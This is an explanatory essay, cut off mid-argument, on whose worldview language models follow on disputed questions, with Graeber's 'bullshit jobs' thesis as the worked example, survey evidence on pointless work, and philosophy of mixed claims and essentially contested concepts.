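# Whose Worldview a Language Model Should Follow on Disputed Questions of Fact and Value

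## The question and how a language model comes to answer it

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions on which informed people disagree, sometimes because they belong to different schools of thought. A market economist and a critical theorist, who studies power relations in institutions, can look at the same office and payroll and give incompatible accounts of what the people there are for. An assistant asked about that office has to give some answer, and that answer will be closer to one school's account than to the other's. The companies that train models therefore have to decide, or leave to chance, whose worldview the answer follows when nobody has asked for a particular one.

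"Do bullshit jobs exist?" is a question of this kind. The anthropologist David Graeber, in *On the phenomenon of bullshit jobs* (2013), gave the name to jobs whose holders secretly believe that nobody needs the work. Suppose that a user types the question into an assistant with nothing before it. The three replies below are constructed for illustration. The first answers in Graeber's terms:

> Yes. Many people in corporate law, public relations and administration do work that they themselves think is pointless, and few others would notice if their jobs vanished. These jobs survive because keeping people busy suits those in power.

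The second answers as a market economist might:

> There are not many pointless jobs. A firm that pays people to do nothing useful loses money, and its shareholders won't tolerate that for long. Work that looks pointless usually serves a purpose that is hard for one employee to see.

The third asks what the words mean:

> Some bullshit jobs exist if the term means jobs that the worker finds pointless, but almost none do if it means jobs that nobody would willingly pay for. Which definition to use is up to you.

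The "yes" answer treats a worker's own verdict as good evidence of what the work is worth, and it attributes the job's survival to power. Graeber granted that there is "no objective measure of social value". He offered a rough test instead, which was to imagine that a whole occupation disappeared and ask what would happen. He wrote that losing nurses or refuse collectors would be catastrophic, but it was not clear to him how humanity would suffer without lobbyists or telemarketers. The test helps, but someone still has to judge what counts as a loss, and to whom.

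The "no" relies on an argument that a business columnist made in The Economist's *Are you stuck in a “bullshit job”?*, a review of the book that Graeber later made of his essay. The columnist argued that executives are unlikely to keep large numbers of useless staff because they face profit targets and pressure from activist investors. The columnist conceded that firms waste a great deal of effort, because the output of a service business is hard to measure and managers may know that half of their workers' time is wasted without knowing which half. The argument assumes that an employer's willingness to pay for a job shows that the job is useful, but it shows, roughly, only that the job is useful to the employer. A lobbyist who wins a subsidy for a client has earned the fee but may have left everyone else worse off, and pressure for profit does not eliminate that job. Graeber replied to the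 economist that where a small minority controls most of the disposable wealth, market demand reflects what that minority finds useful.

The third reply takes a position, although it looks like an abstention and is probably the one a cautious developer would like best. Its choice of two definitions leaves out jobs that are both profitable and harmful. It implies that neither definition is better, which both Graeber and the columnist would deny. It also treats the quarrel as one about words, but even if the two men agreed on a definition, they would still disagree about a matter of cause and effect, namely whether a firm under competitive pressure can go on for years employing people it does not need. "It depends" may still be the best answer available, but it needs a defence, as the other replies do.

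### What kind of question this is

An empirical claim is one that observation could in principle show to be true or false. Graeber's essay contains several, including one from a report on American employment that professional, managerial, clerical, sales and service workers grew from a quarter of the workforce in 1910 to three quarters in 2000. Historians might argue over this for years, for instance about how census takers classified shop assistants, but they would know what sort of record could settle it.

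A normative claim is about what is good or bad, or what somebody ought to do. One example is the claim that it is wrong for employees to keep taking a salary for work they believe is useless. Two people can agree on every fact of a case (the employee does nothing all day, the employer has not noticed, no customer suffers) and still disagree about whether it is wrong, so learning more about the case would not settle their disagreement.

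The question "Do bullshit jobs exist?" asks about a mixed claim, which evidence can test only after a value judgement has fixed what one of its terms means. It has the same grammar as the empirical question "Do black swans exist?", but nobody can count bullshit jobs before deciding what makes a job pointless, and that decision involves values.

Many ordinary questions work the same way. Does advertising create wants? An experiment can measure whether people who saw an advertisement bought more of the product. But whether the advertisement created the want, or told people about something that met a want they already had, depends partly on which desires one regards as a person's own. Does gentrification harm a neighbourhood? Rents and the number of families who move away are recorded, but "the neighbourhood" might mean the streets and buildings, the people who lived there ten years ago, or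 whoever lives there now, and these can fare very differently. Is a given country "neoliberal"? Tariffs, privatisations and welfare spending can be measured, but the word comes mostly from critics of the policies it describes, and some economists doubt that it refers to any one thing, so anyone who answers with a plain "yes" already accepts much of the critics' account.

People often answer such questions differently because they have learned different intellectual traditions, which are schools of inquiry with their own concepts, accepted kinds of evidence and preferred explanations. Graeber and the columnist, for example, would each find the other's starting point odd. Graeber's evidence in the essay is largely what people told him about their work, and his explanation is political. The columnist's evidence is the incentives that executives face, and the columnist's explanation is that monitoring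 is difficult.

A worldview is the body of factual assumptions and values from which a person or a model answers disputed questions. It is broader than a tradition and belongs to an individual. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) uses the word a little more narrowly, for beliefs about what reality is and how it works. In the paper's example, two models are equally helpful and harmless, but one treats human nature as good and the other treats it as selfish. When a user asks whether to give another chance to someone who treated them unfairly, the first model encourages forgiveness and the second advises caution, a difference that their instructions to be helpful don't explain.

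Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "belief" in a functional sense, in which a model has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps to explain and predict its behaviour. This leaves open whether models have beliefs in any further sense, but the functional sense is enough for the question of which answer a user receives.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers make an assistant in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns to predict how documents continue, using a very large collection of books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, points out that a model can continue a speech by Barack Obama well only if it has some internal model of him. The paper uses "persona" to mean any character, real or invented,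 that a model has learned to simulate in this way.

A base model, which has only been pretrained, has no single answer to the question about jobs. It will probably continue the opening of an essay in a radical magazine much as Graeber would, and the opening of a business column much as the columnist would.

The make-up of the collection still matters because it determines which voices a model can simulate well and which it produces most readily. Over 93% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was in English, according to Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*. An extreme case is Talkie, whose developers used only text from before 1931, so its training text could not have included the phrase "bullshit jobs" in Graeber's sense. The Economist reported that Talkie rates God as extremely important and describes itself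 as very proud to be a British citizen, in a passage quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026).

A base model can already serve as a rough assistant. The developer gives it a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, ending with the user's question, and the model continues the text with the Assistant's answer. Marks and colleagues mention an early version that placed fourteen sample conversations before the question, all showing the Assistant being helpful. The model was still only predicting text, but the samples made a helpful reply the most probable continuation.

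In the second stage, post-training, the developer uses human or automated judgements of the model's answers to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what the developer wants. Meta's procedure for Llama 3.1, which Lopez-Sola and colleagues summarise, combined several techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from examples of good answers. Meta also trained a separate reward model on people's preferences between answers. It then had the language model generate several answers to the same request, kept those that the reward model scored highest, and trained the language model on them. The last technique, direct preference optimisation, used pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer to make the language model more likely to produce the preferred one.

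All of this requires a person or program to rank answers. Suppose raters compare the three replies about bullshit jobs and mostly choose the third. The model will then produce replies of that type more often, on this question and perhaps on many others, even if nobody at the company has formed an opinion about pointless work.

Anthropic's researchers regard post-training as refining a character that the model could already simulate. In *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same theory, Anthropic is confident that this is an important part of the truth but less sure that it is the whole. It adds that developers expanded post-training substantially during 2025, and that models with longer post-training may come to resemble human characters less. Whichever account is right, the collection of text makes many answers possible, and post-training makes some of them much more likely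 than others.

A finished model's answers also depend on the system prompt, a piece of text that the company deploying the model places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It may set a tone, forbid certain topics or assign an identity. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used "You are a philosopher." and "You are a tax accountant." as complete system prompts, and found that single sentences like these changed some of the models' answers to a survey about the nature of the world. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes post-training as leaving a range of possible Assistants, with the system prompt and the conversation so far influencing which one the user gets.

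The other is sampling. A model produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the answer. An early pick can determine much of what follows, since a reply that begins with "Yes" will tend to go on to argue for yes. The same model, given the same system prompt and question, can therefore give Graeber's answer one time and the economist's the next.

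### The default, its cause and its merits

A model's default answer is the one it gives when neither the user nor the deploying company has asked for a particular viewpoint. Because the model samples its answers, the default is strictly a range of answers, some more frequent than others, so a single screenshot of a chatbot's opinion is weak evidence of it. Il Post, in *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), notes that experiments on chatbots' opinions call for new profiles or guest accounts, because a chatbot may tailor its replies to earlier conversations with the user.

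In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured how consistently leading models take sides on 107 contested issues in the United States. They asked each model neutrally worded questions over several trials and counted the answers on each side. In 222 of 575 model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the answers fell on one side. Every model that took the full test was that consistent on some issues, including whether golf is a sport. Claude Opus 4 split evenly on whether Ronald Reagan was an effective president, while all the other models consistently answered yes. Developers have since released successors to these models, so the figures are out of date, but the contrast between firm and divided defaults applies to language models generally.

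Their method also shows how much a model's measured default depends on how it is measured. The prompts forced a choice between two positions, and any other answer, such as "It depends on the definition," would have gone into a residual category along with outright refusals. Refusals were common on some topics. Claude Opus 4 declined to give a stance on gun control in 83.3% of cases. Refusals fell sharply when Triedman and Shmatikov added arguments to the prompt, even balanced ones. A tester who asks an open question may therefore report a different default for the same model than a tester who demands a yes or no, and both reports may be accurate.

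How a model answers by default, what causes it to answer that way, and how it ought to answer are separate questions, though people arguing about biased chatbots often confuse them. Triedman and Shmatikov measure how models answer and how arguments change those answers, but decline to judge whether models ought to be more or less open to persuasion. Johnson and colleagues draw the same distinction, citing David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who doubted that claims about what ought to be can be derived from claims about what is. They describe only whose values appear in a model's output.

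Il Post reports that The Economist put questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of social attitudes, to 25 models, and that their answers were often more secular than those of the average respondent in any country covered. This finding describes the models' defaults. It becomes a criticism only with a further premise, such as that a model should resemble the average person. Someone might instead hold that a model should resemble the people who know most about the subject, or that it should offer no view on religious questions. The survey doesn't support any of these premises over the others.

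The fact that models share a default answer doesn't show what caused it, either. Lopez-Sola and colleagues warn that agreement among the models they studied is not independent agreement, because models from different companies share training data and training methods. So if ten models all gave the economist's answer about bullshit jobs, that would not mean each had independently weighed the evidence. Finding the cause takes a different kind of study. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B, and found that the post-trained version described the world as less good and less safe. This kind of comparison can trace a change to post-training, at least for one model, which a survey of finished assistants could not do.

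Knowing why a model gives an answer does not settle what the answer should be, though it can be relevant. A model may learn a correct answer from raters' preferences, or repeat a prejudice that millions of people wrote down in its training text. Suppose a model answers "no" about bullshit jobs mainly because its training text held more business journalism than anthropology. The "no" could still be right, but the model's answer would be no evidence for it, because the same process would have produced the same answer whatever the truth about the jobs.

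## What is known about pointless jobs

Graeber's 2013 essay started from the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that technology would give countries like Britain and the United States a fifteen-hour working week by the end of the century. Graeber thought that the technology had arrived, but that pointless jobs had taken up the time it saved. *Bullshit Jobs* (Graeber, 2018) then built a theory around accounts that workers had sent him. He had used Twitter to ask people to email him these accounts, so he heard mainly from people who already agreed that such jobs exist.

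Graeber's book defines a bullshit job as paid employment "so completely pointless, unnecessary, or pernicious that even the employee cannot justify its existence", where the employee feels obliged, as a condition of the job, to pretend otherwise. This includes jobs that do harm as well as jobs that achieve nothing. Graeber distinguished them from "shit jobs", which are useful but badly paid.

Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2021), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, point out that most researchers treat the meaningfulness of work as a feeling, which can come and go within a week. Graeber instead treated a worker's feeling that a job is meaningless as an accurate report that it lacks social value, because he thought the worker knows best. His disappearance test therefore has two versions. In the essay, the reader judges what would happen if the job vanished, but in an interview with Benedict Clouette,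 the worker judges that nothing would change or that the world might be slightly better off.

Graeber sorted bullshit jobs into five types. Flunkies, such as some door attendants, make their superiors feel important. Goons, among whom he counted telemarketers and lobbyists, harm or deceive people on an employer's behalf. Duct tapers, such as programmers who keep repairing shoddy code, patch up faults that somebody could fix for good. Box tickers, such as journalists on in-house magazines, help an organisation look as if it is doing something it isn't. Taskmasters, often middle managers, create extra work for people who don't need it. These jobs are pointless in different ways. A goon may be very good at getting the employer what it wants. The software would stop working without the duct tapers, whose work is pointless only in the sense that a better-run firm wouldn't need it.

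When Graeber wrote his essay, he had in mind that 20 to 25% of workers did pointless work, according to The Independent's *One third of British employees find their jobs meaningless*. In his book, he raised the estimate to slightly over half of all labour. He started with 37% from a British poll and 40% from a Dutch one, then added the jobs that exist to support pointless jobs, such as cleaning a lobbyist's office. He supposed that these make up 37% of the remaining 63%, which would actually bring the total to about 60%. Soffia and colleagues object that this breaks his own rule that workers know best whether their jobs are pointless. The first 37% already includes cleaners who find their work pointless, so Graeber can only add cleaners who find it useful by overruling their judgment.

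The book also claims that pointless jobs have been increasing rapidly. Graeber had no repeated surveys to support this and relied on the changing mix of occupations. Waiters, barbers and sales clerks had stayed at roughly 20% of the workforce for more than a century, while administrators, consultants, accountants and other "information workers" had multiplied. He inferred that most information workers think their jobs make little difference, though he noted that the category includes scientists, teachers and librarians.

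### How many workers call their jobs useless

Researchers have since studied the question using large surveys of workers. The polling company YouGov wanted to check the claim in Graeber's essay, so it ran the British poll that he used. The economists Dur and van Lent, in *Socially Useless Jobs*, used the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in dozens of countries the same questions. The sociologists Soffia and colleagues used the European Working Conditions Survey, and Walo (2023), in *‘Bullshit’ After All?*, used its American counterpart. The answers below are all from 2015.

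| Study | What workers were asked | Who answered | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Whether their job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | British adults in work | No | 37% |
| Walo | How often their work gives them a feeling of being useful and of having a positive impact on community and society | 1,811 workers in the United States | Rarely or never | 19% |
| Dur and van Lent | Whether they agree that "My job is useful to society" | Over 27,000 workers in 37 countries | Disagree or strongly disagree | 8% |
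| Soffia and colleagues | How often they "have the feeling of doing useful work" | 29,784 employees in 28 EU countries | Rarely or never | 4.8% |

The clearest comparison is in Britain, which YouGov and the international survey both covered in the same year. In YouGov's poll, 37% said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world, while in the international survey only 10% disagreed that their job was useful to society. Part of this gap comes from the answer scale. YouGov's respondents could answer only yes, no or don't know, so those with mixed feelings had no middle option. The international survey let people neither agree nor disagree, and 17% of workers across the 37 countries did so. In an essay on Graeber's critics, Tiratelli adds the undecided to those who disagreed and gets 30% for Britain. Adding the "don't know" answers to YouGov's 37% gives 50%.

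Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the wording. A hairdresser can be sure that customers value a haircut and still hesitate to call it a contribution to the world. When YouGov asked British workers on another occasion how meaningful their jobs were, a lower share, 26%, said their job lacked meaning, including 9% who called it "not meaningful at all". The 9% is close to the international survey's 10%, and the answer these workers chose is also closer to Graeber's definition, which requires a job to be completely pointless.

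The European wording may be too lenient. It doesn't specify whom the work is useful to, so a telemarketer who brings in sales could truthfully report the feeling of doing useful work, even though Graeber's standard requires more than a benefit to the employer. Soffia and colleagues reply that Graeber himself uses the word "useful" and doesn't require a job to make the world a better place. But another researcher, Fabian Dekker, used a different item from the same survey, "I doubt the importance of my work", and put the British share at 9%, compared with 5.6% for Britain and Ireland together on the "useful work" item.

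The wording of the question seems to matter more than the country. Splinter's *Nearly a quarter of all Americans say their jobs are meaningless* reported that 24% of Americans answered no to YouGov's question, though only 480 people responded. Within Europe, Soffia and colleagues found 3% in the Nordic countries. Since Americans gave YouGov fewer negative answers than the British did, nationality is unlikely to explain why Walo's American figure is four times the European one. Walo's respondents also had to consider their impact on society, which is harder to feel on an ordinary working day.

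Both figures are accurate, but an assistant that quotes only "more than a third of British workers" can make pointless jobs look common, and one that quotes only "fewer than one in twenty Europeans" can make them look rare.

Repeated surveys do not support the claim of rapid growth. On the European question, the share fell from 7.2% in 2005 to 5.5% in 2010 and 4.8% in 2015. Dur and van Lent first reported 6% for both 1989 and 2005, but Joanna Syrda of the University of Bath noticed that their code had counted people who gave no answer as agreeing that their jobs were useful. Dur and van Lent's *Corrigendum* (2019) raised these figures to 12% and 10%. The corrected series is 12% in 1989, 10% in 1997, 10% in 2005 and 8% in 2015, which is at most a slight decline. The most recent repeat of any of these surveys is YouGov's *Overall, one third of Britons say their job is not making a meaningful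 contribution ...* (2024), in which 33% of 5,889 British workers answered no, down from 37% nine years earlier.

### Which workers say so

Graeber named the occupations where he expected to find bullshit jobs, so comparing occupations is a harder test of his theory than the overall percentage. A stricter survey question lowers the percentage in every occupation, but it should leave the ranking of occupations roughly the same.

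In the essay, Graeber wrote that he wasn't sure he had ever met a corporate lawyer who didn't think the job was bullshit. In the European data, 1.3% of legal, social and cultural professionals rarely or never felt that their work was useful. For associate professionals in the same fields, who include legal assistants, the figure was 0.2%. It was 1.9% for business and administration professionals and 4.9% for the financial services sector, almost exactly the average. It was higher for refuse workers (9.7%) and cleaners (8.1%), though Graeber had called both occupations plainly useful. The highest figure, 15.2%, was for labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport.

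These categories are broad. The legal one also includes social and cultural workers, so corporate lawyers could be unhappy without changing its overall figure much. The refuse category also includes other unskilled workers. But imprecise categories can't easily explain the pattern across the whole list, where most of the categories at the discontented end are manual workers and most at the contented end are professionals.

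Other surveys give Graeber more support. Dur and van Lent found that more than 14% of sales, marketing and public relations professionals called their jobs socially useless, as did similar shares of finance managers and brokers, and about 14% of assemblers and machine operators. The share was at or near zero among firefighters, police officers, health workers and teachers. Economists were among the twenty occupations with the highest shares. Managers, however, were no more likely than other employees to think their jobs useless, which fits poorly with Graeber's theory of taskmasters. In YouGov's 2024 poll, finance and retail tied for the highest share of workers who saw no meaningful contribution in their jobs, at 53%, though Graeber had counted retail workers among the useful.

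The refuse workers also pose a problem within the theory. Their job is essential by the essay's version of the test, yet nearly one in ten workers in that category say their work is rarely or never useful. Either these workers are right and their jobs are pointless, or workers can be wrong about their own jobs and Graeber cannot count bullshit jobs by polling them.

His claim that such work is harmful has more support. British workers who thought their jobs useless averaged 49.3 on a wellbeing index based on how cheerful, calm and rested they had felt, against 64.5 for other workers. Dur and van Lent found lower job satisfaction among people who wanted a socially useful job and thought they didn't have one. The gap hardly changed when they took wages into account, so better pay does not seem to make up for it. Neither result establishes which causes which, because people who are already depressed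 may underrate their work.

### Alienation and bad management

Soffia and colleagues look at how employers treat workers to explain why somebody who empties bins would think the work useless. They draw on Karl Marx's idea of alienation, according to which work under capitalism frustrates people because others control it and it gives them little chance to develop their abilities. An alienated worker can therefore feel useless even when everybody needs the work done.

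Soffia and colleagues compared the feeling of doing useful work with nearly 60 measures of job quality. The feeling correlated most strongly with having a boss who respects the employee as a person, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Next were being able to apply one's own ideas, also at 0.32, and having enough time to get the job done, at 0.29. Six of the 13 measures with correlations above 0.2 concerned the quality of management. The researchers conclude that bad management and toxic workplaces can keep people from seeing the value of what they do.

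These correlations are modest and come from a single round of interviews. Someone in a bad mood about work may rate both the boss and the job poorly, and someone with nothing useful to do may well get little respect because of it. Dur and van Lent had also tested bad management as an explanation by comparing manufacturing in fourteen countries. They found no more useless jobs where management was worse, but some support for Marx's idea that dividing labour into small repetitive tasks makes useful work look pointless. Soffia and colleagues reply that a national average for management is a poor guide to any one employee's boss, which seems right.

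Soffia and colleagues use workers' own reports to show that few jobs are pointless, and then argue that such reports don't measure a job's social value. This is a fair test of Graeber on his own terms, because he based his theory on such reports. But the surveys can't support their further conclusion that bullshit jobs are intrinsically rare. If a rude manager can make a useful job feel useless, a considerate one can presumably make a useless job feel useful, so the surveys may undercount pointless jobs.

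Walo tested whether occupation still matters once working conditions are equal. His data covered 21 types of occupation, according to the University of Zurich, where he did the research, and he adjusted for how routine the work was, how much autonomy people had and how well they were managed. After these adjustments, people in the occupations Graeber had picked out were still significantly more likely than others to see their jobs as socially useless, except in law, where there was no significant effect. PsyPost (2023), a psychology news site, quotes Walo as saying he was surprised to find these occupations together at the top of the list.

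Adjusting for working conditions can reverse a ranking of occupations. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of well-treated finance workers and 5% of well-treated labourers call their jobs useless, and that among badly treated staff the shares are 30% and 20%. Finance workers are then more likely than labourers to call their jobs useless at either level of treatment. But if 90% of finance workers and only 30% of labourers are well treated, the overall shares are 12% in finance and 15.5% among labourers, so a researcher who looks only at the totals will conclude that labourers doubt their work more. A similar effect could explain why Soffia and colleagues, who ranked occupations without adjusting for conditions, found little support for Graeber while Walo found some. It cannot explain Walo's 19%, which is the share before any adjustment, and the two studies also differ in country and wording.

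Walo does not claim to have shown that the theory is right. His results also confirm that alienation and unfavourable conditions affect how people see their jobs, and he warns that these factors may have nothing to do with whether the work is useful. But he found that bad treatment does not explain all of the doubt that workers in sales, finance and administration have about the usefulness of their jobs. The rest could come from an accurate perception that the work achieves little, or from something he didn't measure, such as the low public reputation of bankers.

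### Tasks instead of jobs

Most jobs contain some tasks that seem worthwhile and others that don't, and workers asked about the whole job have to average them. Graeber recognised this and argued that much of the time spent in useful jobs had also become pointless. He cited a report on American office workers in 2016, who spent 46% of their time on email, administration, interruptions and wasteful meetings. Soffia and colleagues reply that the people who reported answering emails had not said the emails were pointless.

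Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, asked 202 workers in the United States to rate 171 mainly computer-based tasks from their own occupations. For each task, workers rated their agreement with five statements on a five-point scale: the task felt pointless, nothing important would change if they stopped doing it, it did not contribute to the organisation's goals, they would be embarrassed to explain it to an outsider, and they did it only to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances. The five answers tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers combined them into one score.

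Processing loan applications and drafting legal documents were among the tasks that scored high for pointlessness, and planning fundraising events was among those that scored low. A nurse rated ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful but recording patients' vital signs as less meaningful. Workers were also more eager to have an AI system do the tasks they thought pointless, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation increase in the pointlessness score.

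The nurse's records may matter a good deal to whoever treats the patient next, and Ghia and colleagues warn that a task that feels pointless can still serve purposes such as compliance or accountability. Unlike Graeber, they count a contribution to the organisation's goals in a task's favour, so a lobbyist's phone calls would score well on that item of their scale. Their results cannot be used to estimate how much of a working week is pointless, because they chose tasks that suited their study and did not measure the time spent on each.

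### Whether the workers are right

The share of workers who regard their jobs as useless ranges from about one in twenty to more than one in three, depending on the question asked. Dur and van Lent say they cannot judge whether these workers are right, because they, like Graeber, had no objective measure of a job's usefulness.

Dur and van Lent cite work by the economists Benjamin Lockwood, Charles Nathanson and Glen Weyl, who report that jobs in finance and law impose costs on the rest of the economy. Yet the legal professionals in the European survey hardly ever said that their work was useless. These findings could both be correct if the lawyers were thinking of their clients and the economists of everyone else. Interviewing more lawyers would not settle whether the effects on clients or on everyone else should count, because that is a value judgement.

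## Claims that are factual and evaluative at once

Research on well-being faces the same difficulty as research on useless jobs. Psychologists have to decide what well-being is before they can measure it, and they define it in three ways. Some treat it as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, some as satisfaction with life as a whole, and some as functioning well, which includes competence, good relationships and a sense of meaning. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Alexandrova introduced the term "mixed claims" for findings that depend on such a decision, such as the finding that long commutes go with lower well-being.

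Alexandrova defines a mixed claim as a causal or statistical claim in which at least one variable depends on a value judgement, which may be moral, prudential, political or aesthetic. (Prudential values concern what is good for a person.) She mentions only causal and statistical claims for simplicity and allows that theories and measurements can be mixed too, so a claim about how many jobs are useless also counts.

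Researchers can make the value judgement without noticing, by using their field's standard questionnaire, but that judgement can change the result. Alexandrova cites a 2010 article by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether a high income improves well-being therefore depends on which of the two a researcher counts as well-being.

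### Thick, contested and vague concepts

A mixed claim is a whole statement, whereas a thick concept is a single idea that both describes and evaluates. Bernard Williams introduced the phrase in 1985 for concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* quotes him describing them as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Whether an act is brutal depends on what it involves, and its brutality is usually a reason not to do it. "Bad" is a thin concept because calling an act bad condemns it but barely describes it.

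"Bullshit job" is a thick concept because it both describes what a job achieves and condemns the job. But a sentence can contain a thick concept without being a mixed claim. "Cruelty is wrong" does, because it states no relation that evidence could test. The key term of a mixed claim can also sound neutral. Alexandrova counts "unemployment" as partly normative, because someone has to judge what counts as being out of work involuntarily.

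People sometimes reject a thick concept altogether. An atheist may refuse to call anything blasphemous, and someone who respects any job that others freely pay for may refuse to call any job bullshit. That is different from looking for bullshit jobs and finding none, but if a model just answers "no", the answer could mean either.

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) argued that concepts such as art, democracy and social justice have no single correct use that could end disputes about them, even though each side has respectable arguments and evidence. People who disagree about whether a picture is a work of art may not agree about what art is, whereas people who disagree about whether it is painted in oils normally agree about what "painted in oils" means. Gallie imagined a sport rather like skittles, with no points or referees, in which the champions are whoever plays best.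 One team's supporters care most about speed and another's about direction, and each group insists that its own team are the real champions.

Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. It credits somebody with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders of importance.
4. The achievement can take new forms that nobody could have predicted.
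5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the concept.
6. All sides trace their use to an exemplar whose authority they accept, as many political movements do with the French Revolution.
7. It is plausible that their competition keeps the exemplar's achievement alive or develops it further.

Gallie added the conditions about the exemplar and the benefits of competition because the other conditions could also fit a simple confusion, in which one word covers two ideas that never conflicted. In *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, Evnine (2014) regards the exemplar as the key to the whole theory, although other interpreters give it less weight.

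"Bullshit job" fits this list badly because it is a term of disapproval, whereas Gallie's concepts are terms of approval, and because the economists who dispute it don't accept Graeber's essay as an authority. "Useful work" fits better, though its exemplar is hard to identify. Part of the dispute over bullshit jobs may therefore be a confusion that separate terms would clear up. Someone can believe both that a telemarketer finds the job pointless and that it makes money for the firm. But even with separate terms, people would still disagree about which of these facts should count when they judge the job.

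Essentially contested concepts also differ from vague ones. Bowker (2026) makes this point in *When I say essentially contested concept*, addressing medical teachers, who argue about what "competence" means and rarely agree. A vague term has borderline cases. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but everyone agrees that more grains make it more of a heap, and a committee could fix a number without controversy. People disagree about whether a hedge-fund manager is a useful worker for a different reason. Some would put the job near the top of any list of useful occupations and others near the bottom, because they judge usefulness by different standards.

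### Five choices behind one phrase

Deciding what makes a job pointless involves at least five choices. A telemarketer who sells broadband contracts illustrates all of them.

Whether a broadband telemarketer's job is useful depends partly on whom it has to be useful to. The calls make money for the company, take customers from its rivals, help a few households get a better contract and interrupt many more at dinner. The answer also depends on the standard of usefulness, which might be giving people what they are willing to pay for or meeting needs such as health and safety. It also depends on who judges whether the job meets that standard, because the telemarketer, the sales director and the person who answers the phone may disagree.

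The verdict also depends on what the job is compared with. If one company stopped making calls, it would lose sales to its rivals, but if all of them stopped on the same day, each might keep roughly the customers it has. Finally, the verdict depends on how pointless a job must be to count as "bullshit". Perhaps one call in fifty helps somebody. The job then wouldn't count if the word means completely pointless, as in Graeber's definition, but it would if the word means mostly pointless.

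Whose benefit counts and what a benefit is are matters of value, but who should judge is partly a matter of fact, because some people are better placed than others to know what the calls achieve.

### Four definitions applied to four jobs

The effect of these choices is easiest to see when the facts are fixed. For each of the four invented workers below, the employer or client knows exactly what the worker does and is willing to pay for it.

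- A refuse collector empties household bins for a city. His supervisor bullies him, and he has come to think that the work is pointless. If nobody collected refuse, the city would have a serious health problem within weeks.
- A hedge-fund manager loves her work and thinks it worthwhile. Most of her profit comes from trading slightly earlier than slower investors, who lose what her clients gain. If all hedge funds closed, other traders would keep prices about as accurate as they are now.
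- A telemarketer thinks his job is pointless. Nearly all the customers he signs up would otherwise have bought much the same service from another company.
- A litigator is content with her work, which is to represent a company in disputes with its competitors. Each side hires more lawyers because the other side does, and the results would be much the same if both hired half as many. If there were no litigators at all, many people could not enforce a contract.

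Each column of the table defines a bullshit job differently. A job is bullshit by the worker's verdict if the person doing it thinks it is pointless. It is bullshit by the test of social loss if society would lose little were the whole occupation to vanish. It is bullshit by willingness to pay if no well-informed employer or client would pay for it. It is bullshit by net social product if it adds little or nothing to what everyone has in total, after subtracting rivals' losses.

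| Job | Worker's verdict | Loss to society if the occupation vanished | Employer's willingness to pay | Social product net of rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse collector | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Not bullshit | Not bullshit |
| Hedge-fund manager | Not bullshit | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Bullshit |
| Telemarketer | Bullshit | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Bullshit |
| Litigator | Not bullshit | Not bullshit | Not bullshit | Bullshit |
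| Number of bullshit jobs | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The number of bullshit jobs ranges from none to three depending on the definition, although nothing about the workers changes. Two definitions can also give the same number but pick out different jobs. Going by the worker's verdict, two jobs are bullshit, and the test of social loss also gives two, but only the telemarketer's job is counted both times. Two studies using these definitions could therefore report the same percentage and still disagree about half of the jobs.

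Whether the litigator passes depends on the alternative she is compared with. The test of social loss measures what would be lost if every litigator disappeared at once, including those who enforce ordinary contracts, so she passes. She fails the test of net social product because it measures what she adds while her opponents keep their own lawyers.

Under the test of willingness to pay, a job passes whenever a well-informed employer chooses to pay for it, so a job can count as bullshit only if the employer has made a mistake. Alexandrova describes the same effect in research on well-being, where a definition can rule out a finding before anyone collects data. A psychologist who measures well-being by asking people how satisfied they are cannot discover someone who complains constantly and is nevertheless doing well. Likewise, if the worker's verdict decides which jobs are bullshit, researchers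 can never find a contented person in a bullshit job.

Alexandrova warns of two dangers in mixed claims. The first, which she calls inattention, is failing to notice one's own value judgement. A civil servant told her of a British Treasury economist who declared, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" The second, imposition, occurs when researchers build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. A model that replies "No, firms don't pay for useless work" risks both, because it treats the employer's standard as the meaning of "useless" and passes that standard on to users who may not share it.

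### The case for separating facts from values

One remedy would be for the model to report the facts and leave the evaluation to the user. The argument for this can be set out in steps:

1. An answer to a mixed question has a factual part, about what is true under a given definition, and an evaluative part, about which definition to use.
2. Evidence can settle the factual part without any moral or political judgement.
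3. A model may know more than the user about the facts, but it has no special authority on values.
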